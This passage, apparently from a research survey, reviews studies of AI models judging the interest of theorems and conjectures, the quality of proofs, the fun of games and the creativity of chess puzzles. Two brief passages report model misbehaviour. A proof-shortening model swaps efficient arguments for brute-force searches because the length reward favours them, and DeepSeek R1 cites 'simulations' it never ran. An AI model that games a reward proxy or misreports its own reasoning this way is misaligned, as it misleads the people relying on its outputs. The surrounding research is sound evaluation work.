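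The prompt's wording probably helped the judge here. The prompt was about how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result, which is closer to reputation than to interest. A judge could answer well by predicting what mathematicians value, even if it would not pick the same results itself.

More surprisingly, knowing how often later proofs used a theorem barely improved on the 15 features in predicting whether mathematicians singled it out. Their choices were about as predictable when a theorem was new as after years of use. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sort new theorems automatically, since the sorting has to happen before later proofs show which ones are useful.

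### Shared and individual weights

Marking a main result, compiling a list and naming a theorem are different activities, and the people who do them could be looking for different things. To find out, Gangloff split each group's weights into two parts,

w = w₀ + δ,

where w₀ is the same for all the groups and δ is the group's own deviation. The fitting procedure keeps δ small unless the data require otherwise. If the groups have similar standards, ranking theorems by w₀ alone should lose little.

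On marked theorems, the shared weights alone reached an AUROC of 0.758, and adding the group's deviation raised it to 0.783. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights alone provided 91% of the total improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). The corresponding share was 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

These percentages are somewhat inflated because Gangloff fitted the shared weights partly on the group whose choices they then predicted. A harder test uses weights fitted on one group to predict another's choices. Weights fitted on named theorems reached only 0.706 on marked ones, a margin 73% as large as that of weights fitted on the marked theorems themselves. Across all six such pairings, this percentage ranges from 73% to 95%.

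The groups had similar weights but singled out few of the same theorems. This can happen because each group picks a tiny fraction of the library, and many theorems have long, deep proofs. Both groups can favor such theorems and still choose different ones for reasons that the features don't measure. The high shares therefore show only that the groups agree about these 15 features, and they could disagree about everything else.

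The shared weights favor theorems that are new, that state their hypotheses explicitly, and that have deep proofs drawing on several subfields. They also favor proofs that are long relative to the statement. This is nearly the opposite of the economy that Hardy admired in proofs such as Euclid's, which shows in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes. The weights therefore describe importance better than they describe beauty.

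Gangloff found no sign in the weights that mathematicians in different subfields, such as algebra and probability, favor different things. Such differences might be expected, and Gangloff cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who contrasted the problem-solving culture of combinatorics with the theory-building culture of other areas. Weights fitted separately for each subfield did slightly worse than the pooled weights, by 0.010 to 0.026, because each had fewer theorems to learn from. For about 30 categories of research papers, the difference between separate and pooled weights was close to zero. Subfields may still have distinct tastes that the features can't capture, such as a liking for pictures or for exact formulas.

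Individual authors had stable preferences, especially in how strongly they favored deep results. But adding an author's own weights gave only a 0.008 improvement in predicting which results that author would put in an introduction.

### Other libraries and research papers

The shared weights also predicted well in two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which suggests that they reflect more than the habits of Mathlib's contributors. Gangloff applied them without refitting, using the five features that all three libraries have in common. On Metamath's list of a hundred famous theorems, they reached an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted on Metamath itself. On HOL Light theorems named after a person, they reached 0.749, compared with 0.715 for weights fitted on HOL Light, though there were only 55 such theorems.

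They failed on Metamath theorems with other kinds of names, with an AUROC of 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of those names belong to elementary laws, such as the commutative law. People name such laws because they refer to them often, so a name can reflect convenience as well as esteem.

The features did much worse on ordinary research papers. Gangloff took 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which results appeared in each paper's introduction. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than guessing, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669.

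This task is harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems, whereas most of the alternatives in Mathlib are routine lemmas. The features also lack their best source of information, because a proof in a paper leaves implicit most of the results it depends on, while a formal proof lists them all. A judge model is therefore most useful for informal mathematics, where there is less to calculate.

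### Whether the judge remembered the papers

To check for reliance on memory, Gangloff used papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the judge and the language models used for some of the features. The judge's AUROC was slightly higher on these papers than on older papers in the same fields (0.702 compared with 0.674), whereas reliance on memory should have made it lower. The features' AUROC was also higher on the newer papers, at 0.590 compared with 0.526.

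Gangloff attributes the improvement to the older files, many of which are missing parts of the paper. This explains the features' gain better than the judge's, since the judge read only statements. If something else made the newer papers easier, it could have hidden a small benefit from memory on the older ones, but a large benefit is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

The test covers research papers rather than Mathlib's lists, which the judge may have seen in training. Gangloff also used earlier versions of the library to test whether the judge could predict which theorems curators would later add to the lists. The judge did well, with an AUROC between 0.845 and 0.891, but most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem, that were famous long before anyone formalized them. Predicting these additions doesn't require any taste for new mathematics.

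### Definitions and close variants

Mathlib's contributors also mark the main definitions in a file. The judge could barely tell which ones they had marked, with an AUROC of 0.549. The 15 kinds of feature did a little better at 0.609, and later use did best at 0.677, which is the reverse of the result for theorems. A definition is valuable mostly for what people can do with it, which its wording doesn't reveal. Gangloff also checked whether the features of definitions that existed in July 2024 predicted how much people would use them later. The features added nothing to a prediction based on current use.

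Theorems are also hard to judge when the alternatives are similar. In the experiment with dull variants, the judge often preferred a variant to the result that mathematicians had singled out. The features ranked the original first in 62% of groups, but most of this success came from a leak. Some features measured how predictable a statement was from the text before it in the file, and people write that text to lead up to the theorem. Without those features, and with trivial variants included, the remaining features ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for guessing.

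The fitted weights also mostly reflected how the language model writes variants. Gangloff fitted them without any special cases, leaving out features that directly reveal how a variant was made, and then tested them on special cases. They ranked the original above the special case in only 16% of pairs. Someone using these weights to choose between a theorem and a special case of it would usually get the special case, which covers less.

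Both studies found models weakest at choosing among similar machine-written items. The judge in Gangloff's experiment scored each statement separately and might have done better comparing the variants directly. But even when a result that people had singled out was paired with an ordinary lemma from the same file, the judge preferred that result only 65% of the time.

### What ratings and selections leave out

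R² and AUROC measure different things, so the two studies' scores don't show whether models are better at judging contest problems or theorems. The standards used to score the models also have different weaknesses.

The ratings at least measure what Mishra and colleagues wanted to measure. But the raters would never have to work on the problems, so they had much less reason to think carefully than a mathematician choosing what to spend a year on. They also weren't required to have research experience, which would have helped them judge, for instance, whether an idea might be useful elsewhere.

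People who know the subject make the selections, but fame, convention and teaching needs also influence what they choose. For example, a result by a well-known mathematician is more likely to get a name. People can also overlook an interesting lemma in a paper that hardly anyone reads, so it counts as uninteresting in the data.

Gangloff replies that these influences affect different selections. Teaching affects what goes into a curriculum and priority affects naming, but neither decides which theorems a contributor marks as the main results of a file. A preference that appears in all three kinds of selection is therefore unlikely to come from any one of these influences. This is a good argument about the influences Gangloff lists, but the people who made the three selections were trained in much the same mathematical culture and could have learned the same prejudices.

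Expert ratings would avoid some of the problems of both standards. Gangloff cites a 2026 survey in which Quaresma and Graziani asked experts what makes geometry theorems interesting. The answers fell into six groups: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or teaching relevance. Gangloff's features measure some form of depth but largely omit history and aesthetic value.

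### Experts on new conjectures

Two studies from November 2026 compared judge models' assessments of model-written conjectures with a mathematician's. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) had one mathematician and a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score 15 conjectures from 0 to 1 with the same rubric. The scores correlated at 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.85), and the judge model's were 0.16 higher on average. The rubric covered clarity, plausibility, potential usefulness and relevance to a known theorem, so the study tested agreement about quality more than about interest.

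*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) came closer to testing research taste. Claude Opus 5.5 read published papers and proposed two new conjectures for each, one using any strategy it chose and one after mapping how earlier theorems in the area build on one another. For each of 12 papers, a mathematician who had written it compared the two conjectures without knowing which method had produced which. Three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also judged which conjecture was the better contribution to the field.

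The majority of the judges agreed with the mathematician on 9 of the 12 pairs. Given how often each side preferred each method, chance alone would produce agreement on about 53% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore

(0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47.

With only 12 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 47% to 91%. The result is promising given that both candidates come from the same model and start from the same paper. A second mathematician might have agreed with the first no more often than the judges did.

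Across all 30 papers, the judges favored the conjectures based on the map of earlier theorems in 63% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. They considered these conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful, but usually found the others more plausible. It is harder to tell from 12 pairs whether mathematicians would also accept less plausibility in exchange for these qualities, and the answer could depend on who has to try to prove the conjecture.

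## Can the quality of a proof be scored once it is known to be correct?

A theorem usually has many correct proofs, and mathematicians care which one they get. This hardly mattered for AI systems while they struggled to find any correct proof. The best models now pass most tests of correctness, so those tests no longer show much about how good their proofs are.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark for comparing correct proofs. They thought mathematicians disagree too much about quality for a single score to make sense, so they chose five proxies that a computer can measure. The 382 problems come mostly from high-school competitions. Each has a definite final answer, but a model must also write a full proof.

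### The correctness gate

A proof is included in the comparison only if it passes two checks by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, one that the final answer is right and one that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. Petrov and colleagues compared the results of these checks on 200 solutions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and settled the disagreements by hand. The checks were right for 93.5% of the solutions. Ten of the 13 mistakes were proofs that passed despite missing an important step.

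They added the gate because models that fail to solve a problem often write wrong proofs that look elegant, much like Poincaré's false inspirations. Without the gate, the five most accurate models did worse on nearly every measure, and most of the weaker ones did better. Step-3.5-Flash, a weak model, rose from seventh to first of 13 at avoiding heavy calculation, because many of its wrong solutions were sweeping arguments with no details to calculate.

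Scoring only correct proofs can also make a model's style look better than it is. Qwen3.5-397B ranked fourth at avoiding calculation, and Petrov and colleagues found that it tends to look for a neat idea where other models work through algebra. But it solved only 29% of the problems. If it succeeds mainly where a neat idea exists, its failures on other problems don't lower its style score. Petrov and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison on the 131 problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved, and the rankings barely changed.

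### The five measures

Conciseness is about how much of a proof is padding. A model rewrites the proof as briefly as it can without changing the argument, and the score is

C = words in the original / words in the shortened version.

Suppose one proof has 600 words and shrinks to 400, while another has 400 words and shrinks to 160. Their scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so the first proof counts as more concise even though it is longer. Scores within 10% of each other count as a tie.

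A judge model reads two correct proofs of the same problem and picks the one with greater computational ease, meaning it relies less on calculation and checking cases. It separately picks the one with greater cognitive simplicity, meaning its argument is easier to follow. The two picks can differ, since a page of routine algebra may contain no difficult ideas.

Diversity is about whether a model has more than one way to solve a problem. Each model writes four proofs, and a language model groups the correct ones by technique. If pᵢ is the share of a model's proofs that use technique i, its diversity is the entropy

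H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If two of the four proofs use induction, one uses coloring and one uses an inequality, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and H is about 1.04. Four proofs by the same technique give 0, and four different techniques give 1.39. The models mostly repeated themselves, with averages between 0.17 and 0.41. Using one technique three times and another once would give 0.56.

Adaptivity is the share of attempts in which a model gives a correct proof using a technique it was told to use. The 445 requested techniques came from human solutions. Petrov and colleagues consider adaptivity the only measure on which a higher score is better for everyone. On the other measures, the preferred score can depend on the reader. For example, an expert may want a terse proof, while a student needs the details.

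### Agreement with people

Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs. They also judged which proof was more insightful and which was more elegant, qualities ProofRank does not measure. Agreement between two annotators scored 100% if their judgments matched, 50% if only one had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs, so random answers would score about 50%.

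| Quality | Agreement between people | Agreement of ProofRank's measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Insightfulness | 85.1% | no measure |
| Elegance | 83.0% | no measure |

The judge model therefore agreed with people about calculation and ease of following roughly as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement fell to about 66% when the model scored each proof separately from 0 to 10 instead of comparing two proofs.

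The conciseness measure agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but both levels of agreement are only a little better than guessing. Annotators found that proofs were wordy in different ways, and they disagreed about which kind of wordiness was worse. The measure is at least consistent, since using a different model to shorten the proofs hardly changed the ranking. It also did better than counting words, which agreed with people only 42% of the time.

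Petrov and colleagues checked the other two measures, diversity and adaptivity, without comparing them with people's ratings. For diversity, they regrouped random subsets of the solutions, and about 88% of pairs stayed together or apart as before. The groups are therefore fairly stable, though mathematicians might group the solutions differently. For adaptivity, they compared the judge with GPT-5.4 on 100 proofs, settled the disagreements by hand, and estimated that the judge was right 91% of the time about whether a proof really used the requested technique.

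### Rankings and accuracy

ProofRank uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the comparisons into ratings. An AI model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about 73% of their comparisons, excluding ties. The table shows six of the 13 AI models.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
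| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The 13 models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would beat them in about 99% of comparisons. The best model in cognitive simplicity would beat the worst in only about 65% of comparisons.

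Adaptivity correlates strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.89), as expected, because an attempt succeeds only if the proof is correct. The other four measures have correlations with accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4. Petrov and colleagues conclude that these four measures capture something that accuracy doesn't. That is probably right, but with 13 models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The three most accurate models also hold the top rating on every measure except diversity.

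### Asking for a better style

Petrov and colleagues then told the models which style to write in. Nearly all complied, but some instructions made them much less accurate. A strong request for brevity raised the median model's conciseness by 1,114 points and lowered its accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points. A milder request produced more than half of the gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy. Asking for less calculation lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, and asking for an easier proof lowered it by 1.8.

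"Accuracy" here means passing both parts of the gate. Models attempting short proofs often skipped a difficult step or stated it without proof, so many of the rejected proofs may have had the right idea. A specialist who could supply the missing step might even prefer such a proof. How much brevity lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on how much a proof can leave the reader to fill in and still pass.

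### Shortening formal proofs

In Lean, a model can't shorten a proof by leaving a gap, because the proof would no longer pass. This makes length a convenient target for training. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, wanted to shorten proofs like the one that an AI system called Seed-Prover wrote for a 2025 Olympiad problem. It ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the ordinary written version. They trained a small language model to rewrite Lean proofs, using two methods. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward of

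(old length − new length) / old length

if the new proof was valid and no longer than the old one, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76, as the system did for one problem from the Putnam undergraduate competition, would earn 0.93. With repeated rewriting, the system shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one set of competition problems and 57% on a harder set.

The shorter proofs usually ran faster too, but some were much slower, typically when the model replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. In the domino problem, this would mean replacing the coloring argument with a computer search because the search takes fewer words to request. The change still earns a higher reward, though Hardy would have considered the new proof worse.

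Gu and colleagues measured length, running time and value as training data, none of which shows whether people find the shortened proofs easier to understand. Removing commands that do nothing must help, but a very compressed proof can be as hard to read as a needlessly long one. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried to improve proofs without aiming to shorten them. Its system looks for parts of a proof that could stand as general lemmas, proves them separately, and rebuilds the original proof from them. A judge model scored the results for readability and four other qualities.

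The method that shortened proofs more did not always score higher for readability. On 12 Putnam problems from 2025, the system cut fewer words than a rival method (4.5% compared with 8.3%), but its proofs scored higher for readability (4.26 compared with 3.99). On 96 older Putnam problems, it cut more and also scored higher. The readability scores are uncertain, since the judge and a human reviewer preferred the same version in only 21 of 28 cases (75%). With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%.

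Lemmas can also make a proof longer without helping. Proving a 50-step argument once as a lemma saves about 100 steps if the proof needs it three times, but adds length if the proof needs it only once. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured this in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. About 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Some of this gap may exist because Mathlib is an edited library and the projects are not. A lemma used only once can also help a reader by dividing a long argument into parts, so the extra length isn't always a fault.

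A proof's length also doesn't reflect the order of its steps. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) describes a method that rearranges a formal proof so that readers have fewer intermediate results to remember at once. A proof that uses each result soon after establishing it should be easier to read than one with the same steps in a scattered order. But memory load is also a proxy for legibility, which the paper calls "subjective and multifaceted".

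*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) offers a more direct standard by defining a formal proof as readable if a person can understand it as easily as an informal version. Researchers could test this by giving each version to a different group of readers and asking both groups the same questions. Some AI proofs would clearly fail. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) is based on Lean proofs by a system called AxiomProver. Its authors had to reconstruct the ideas from the code before they could explain them, and their account does not resemble the original proofs. They attribute this mainly to Lean, which requires every routine detail.

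### What mathematicians say about particular AI proofs

The most detailed comments on the style of an AI proof concern the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It generalized Erdős's square grid construction by replacing the whole numbers behind the grid with a sequence of ever larger number systems.

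*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, contains a simplified proof and their individual reactions. Four praised the argument in aesthetic terms. Noga Alon wrote that it applies number theory "in an elegant and clever way", and Daniel Litt found it clever and natural. Melanie Matchett Wood called it a beautiful application of number theory. Arul Shankar described "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea" and thought it well written. Two others, Timothy Gowers and Jacob Tsimerman, would have recommended it to a top journal.

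The complaints were milder and mostly about other things. The joint part of the paper calls one step "unnecessarily subtle", because the model carefully balanced two quantities when a known result meant it didn't have to. Will Sawin noticed that the construction needs only one prime number, while the model used many. Thomas Bloom expected some specialists to be a little disappointed, since the proof introduces no new geometric tools. Wood objected that the proof did not properly cite closely related earlier work.

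So the mathematicians admired the idea more than the details of its execution. People had used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition before the nine read it, so Shankar's praise for the writing is not purely praise for the model. The nine were not a random sample, since OpenAI had asked Litt to check the proof, for example, and they all knew that a machine had just solved a famous problem. Their comments are good evidence that a model can produce an argument that experts find beautiful, but one celebrated proof can't show how often this happens.

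Another AI proof from 2026 is closer to Erdős's ideal. Physics World reports that a model solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem in less than a page by avoiding the probability theory that people had always used. The article also quotes a comparison of the proof to those from the Book.

### Whether the measures track beauty

Petrov and colleagues describe their measures as aspects of quality and don't claim that they add up to beauty. Their annotations allow a small test of whether the measures do. People's judgments of elegance correlated at 0.51 with their judgments of computational ease, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Conciseness was essentially unrelated to elegance, but the annotators barely agreed about conciseness, which may have hidden a real connection.

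One pair of proofs shows what the annotators were responding to. The problem is to place as many rooks as possible on a 2025 × 2025 board so that none attacks four others. A rook attacks four others only if there is a rook somewhere on each of its four sides, so in a valid arrangement every rook away from the edge has a clear path to the edge in at least one direction. If each of these rooks slides along its clear path to the edge, no two rooks end up on the same square. There can't be more rooks, then, than the 8,096 edge squares, and placing a rook on every edge square reaches that number.

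The other proof gets the same bound by defining several sets of rooks and tracking their overlaps. Both annotators called the first proof more elegant and more insightful, though also wordier. In this case, choosing the proof that was computationally easier or cognitively simpler would have matched their judgment, but choosing the more concise one would not.

Even a perfect conciseness score would not capture what Hardy meant by economy, which was using few ideas. The score measures only unnecessary words, because the shortened version of a proof has to keep the original argument. A terse list of 9,000 separate checks would therefore count as concise. Computational ease would penalize the list, but none of the five measures covers unexpectedness or whether a proof's ideas are useful elsewhere.

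In research mathematics, favoring cognitive simplicity could even lead a judge to choose the worse proof. Tsimerman called the unit distance construction intimidating even for someone who knows what is going on, yet other mathematicians found it beautiful. This fits Inglis and Aberdein's finding that mathematicians' ratings of beauty and simplicity are almost unrelated. A judge that always preferred the easier argument might do well on school competitions, where a neat trick is often the best solution, but badly on proofs that need difficult ideas.

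A proper test would show mathematicians many pairs of correct proofs, without saying who wrote them, and ask which proof in each pair is more beautiful. Researchers could find the combination of measures that best predicts the answers on some problems, then test it on others. The annotators' agreement about elegance suggests that there is something to predict. The three researchers among them agreed 89% of the time, but they had discussed the project together. The outside annotator agreed with them only 73% of the time, on just 22 pairs. A larger panel of independent mathematicians would be needed to find out how much of the agreement came from shared taste and how much from working together.

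## Can a model tell whether a game is fun or a chess puzzle beautiful?

A judge can read a whole proof before assessing it, but a game is harder to judge on paper because its rules don't show what it is like to play. Somebody has to play it or imagine playing it. Chess puzzles are in between, because the position is visible but most of the beauty is in a solution the solver has yet to find. Programs can help with both games and puzzles because they can play through games and search for solutions much faster than people can.

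### Ludi and Yavalath

The best-known early attempt was Ludi, a program Cameron Browne and Frederic Maire described in *Evolutionary Game Design* (2010). Ludi had computer players play a board game against each other and measured dozens of criteria from their play, such as how long the games lasted and how often they ended in a draw. Browne had people rank existing games, and fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted total matched their rankings as closely as possible. Ludi then made new games by combining and altering the rules of existing ones, and used the weighted total to decide which to keep.

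One of these games, Yavalath, was good enough to be published. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row without a fourth. Threatening to make four therefore forces the other player to block, sometimes in a place where the blocking piece completes a losing three.

A weighted total of so many criteria can match a set of rankings partly by chance, so people's reactions to new games are a better test of it. Yavalath is evidence that at least one of Ludi's games was worth playing, but it is weaker evidence of how well the total ranks games, because people picked Yavalath out from the others.

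### First impressions of new games

People usually decide whether a game looks fun before playing it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied these first impressions using 121 two-player games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The players take turns placing pieces on a grid, usually trying to get a certain number in a row, but the board size and rules vary. In one game, the first player may place two pieces on the opening move. Without playing the games, 238 people judged how fair they were and another 246 judged how fun they would be.

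To judge fairness, participants estimated the chance of a draw, d, and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw, w. The first player's expected payoff is then

(1 − d)(2w − 1).

A game's payoff is 1 if the first player is sure to win, −1 if the first player is sure to lose, and 0 if the game is fair. Someone who expects a draw 20% of the time, and expects the first player to win 75% of the other games, gives the game a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

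Collins and colleagues predicted these estimates well with a simulated beginner that looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it helps its own line or blocks the opponent's, and usually picks a high-scoring one. Six simulated games were enough to produce an estimate. The beginner's payoffs had an R² of 0.81 with people's averages, compared with 0.65 for a simulated expert that searched about five moves deep and 0.47 for random play. The researchers concluded that the beginner captured essentially everything predictable, because two halves of the human panel agreed with an R² of only 0.82. But if that figure wasn't corrected for each half being smaller than the full panel, the highest R² a model could be expected to reach is about 0.95, and the beginner missed some of the predictable variation.

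To estimate how fun a game is, they used three features of the simulated games: how balanced the game is, how much a player gains by thinking instead of moving at random, and how long it lasts. They counted a medium length as best. This is Ludi's method with far fewer criteria. People disagreed more about fun than about fairness, and no simple rule about the board explained their ratings. The games people expected to be most fun tended to have large boards, but the highest-rated game was on a 5 × 5 board where three in a row loses, which is half of Yavalath's rule.

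These ratings measure how fun people expect a game to be. Nobody in the experiment played the games, so the ratings can't reflect whether a dull-looking game turns out to be absorbing or a clever-looking one becomes tedious after two rounds. A judge model that matched the ratings perfectly would be good at predicting first impressions, which would help people choose what to try but not what to keep playing.

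### Language models on fairness and fun

For *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same 121 games as human participants, with nearly the same instructions. They asked how fair and how fun each game was because the two questions are difficult in different ways. Fairness is fairly well defined, but judging it requires predicting how the game will go. Judging fun usually requires such predictions too, and also deciding what makes a game fun and how much each factor matters. Participants and models could use any definition of fun, and rated each game from 0 (the least fun for this kind of grid game) to 100 (the most fun). About 20 people answered each question about each game, so each model also answered it 20 times.

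For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate what the payoff would be if both sides played perfectly. The table gives the R² between that payoff and each model's estimates. The first three models gave one set of answers immediately and another after writing out their reasoning, while the others always reasoned first.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.30 |
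| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| o1 | – | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 0.66 |
| o3 | – | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.82 |

People's estimates had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play. The three older models also came closer to people's estimates when they reasoned first. The models that always reasoned were generally even closer, and o3 was the closest. GPT-5 was closer than o3 to perfect play but further from people's estimates.

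One of the games, for example, is played on a 5 × 5 board where three in a row wins, but the first player's diagonal rows don't count. The first player can always win by starting in the center. Wherever the second player replies, either the center's row or its column is still otherwise empty. The first player puts a second piece next to the first on that line, which leaves both ends open, and the second player can block only one. People judged the game perfectly fair, with an average payoff of 0.00. GPT-5 gave it a payoff of −0.29 at low reasoning effort, 0.49 at medium and 1.00 at high. The answer at high effort is correct, but it is also the furthest from people's average.

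A model can therefore disagree with people about fairness because it judges fairness better than they do. Nobody can confidently say the same about fun, because there is no perfect-play answer to check against. Judging fairness correctly might even make a model worse at predicting what beginners enjoy, since they can enjoy a game that an expert knows is already decided. Collins and colleagues had asked the models to assume that both players play "reasonably". When they changed this to "optimally", o3's answers moved about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, so o3 had apparently been allowing for human mistakes. GPT-5's answers barely changed, and the researchers found it hard to make it answer like a beginner.

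Models that answered directly matched people's ratings of fun poorly, and models that reasoned first generally did better. For fairness, more advanced models had been closer to people, up to o3, but for fun they were not consistently closer. For some games, one group of people expected fun and another expected boredom, and most models' repeated answers did not reproduce this split.

The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In the six models whose reasoning the researchers could read, nearly every explanation of a fun rating mentioned how challenging and strategically rich the game was. Balance came up in 48% to 86% of the explanations, depending on the model, and length in 53% to 91%. Balance and length are two of the three features that Collins and colleagues had used to predict people's ratings, so models that neglect them would probably disagree with people about some games.

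Only between 11% and 41% of the three reasoning models' explanations of fun also worked through any sequence of moves, while at least 94% compared the game to a familiar one. Such comparisons can mislead. DeepSeek R1 likened a game of four in a row on a 4 × 9 board to Connect 4 and began to reason as if pieces had to be stacked in columns, which this game doesn't require. It then rated the game 38 out of 100, partly citing a 75% win rate for the first player in "simulations", although it had not worked through any. The percentages of explanations are approximate because another model, o3, did the counting, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

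### What inventors thought of their own games

A designer has to judge games that nobody has made yet. In Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, 484 people each rated 11 grid games and then invented one they thought would be fun. About half also rated how fun their own game would be. These ratings had almost no relationship (R² near zero) with a fun score calculated from the simulated beginner's play.

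This is only weak evidence against the simulated score. Each game had one rater, its inventor, so differences between harsh and generous raters add noise. Most inventors also thought their games would be fun, which left little variation to predict.

The score did better at predicting which games people would invent. Collins and colleagues assumed that the probability of inventing a game g is proportional to

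p(g) × e^(θU(g)),

where p(g) is how likely a language model considers the game after reading the examples that the inventor saw, and U(g) is the simulated fun score. If θ were zero, the fun score would make no difference. The best fit was 5.7. Five in a row has a fun score of 0.59 on a 10 × 10 board and 0.39 on a 5 × 5 board, so the larger version should be e^(5.7 × 0.20), or about three times, as likely, other things equal. In the experiment, 19 people invented the larger version and 5 invented the smaller one.

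That fits the idea that people imagine playing a game while inventing it, though they may instead have chosen 10 × 10 because they like round numbers. When a new group rated 108 of the invented games, the ratings tended to be higher than those of the original 121. So the inventors had achieved some of what they intended, even though the simulated score couldn't reproduce their opinions of their own games.

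The simulation also leaves out anything that happens away from the board. One participant invented a game in which players must get four in a row and yell "Floofy" to win. The researchers couldn't simulate it, though the yelling may well be the most enjoyable part of the game.

### Judges that see the game being played

In 2026, researchers have mostly tested judge models on complete video games, giving them evidence from play instead of a description of the rules. Agreement with people is sometimes high. *GameAnything* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between an AI evaluator and two human annotators on 40 generated games, and the evaluator's ranking of the six models that made the games matched the annotators' ranking. However, the scores were for content, playability and presentation, and a game can do well on all three without being fun.

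*AAAWorld* (2026) comes closer to an overall verdict. It trained a reviewer model on people's ratings of how much of a reference game's quality an AI-made version achieved. On games kept for testing, the reviewer was off by an average of about 7.5 points out of 100 when it watched recordings of people playing, and about 7.9 when a smaller version of it played the games itself. The trained reviewer beat untrained models, which shows that training on human ratings helps, but likeness to a good game is also a proxy for fun.

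Agreement was lower in *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), which had models turn films into games. Human and model players filled in questionnaires after playing, and their scores correlated at 0.60. The models gave higher scores, averaging 47.7 compared with 36.6 for people. Only one person rated each game, so noise must have lowered the correlation. If a single player's score had a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation we could expect would be √0.5, or about 0.71, and 0.60 would be a respectable result.

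Models may also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *PREFER* (2026), five judge models broadly agreed about which games deserved high ratings, though they gave different weight to immersion and to how well the challenge suited the player. Such agreement shows that the ratings are not random, but the models could have learned the same mistaken idea of fun from similar training data.

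### A reward for surprising chess puzzles

Chess puzzles suit this kind of research better than new board games because strong chess programs, called engines, can check whether a solution works and roughly measure how surprising it is. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (October 2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues used both measurements to train a puzzle generator at Google DeepMind.

They first trained neural networks to generate chess positions, using about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site that extracts puzzles from its users' games. They then trained one of these networks further by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a legal position that passed two tests, 0 for a legal position that failed either, and −2 for an illegal position.

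The first test, uniqueness, required the best move's chance of winning to be at least 50 percentage points higher than the second-best move's, according to the chess engine Stockfish. A puzzle with several good answers is less satisfying and harder to check.

The second test was for counter-intuitiveness, on the theory that a brilliant move often looks bad at first. An engine will reject such a move when it searches only a few moves ahead but find it when it searches further. Feng and colleagues considered many measurements of this kind and chose their weights using 39 hand-picked counter-intuitive puzzles that players find appealing and 45 hand-picked counterexamples, taken from chess books, Lichess and early outputs of the generator.

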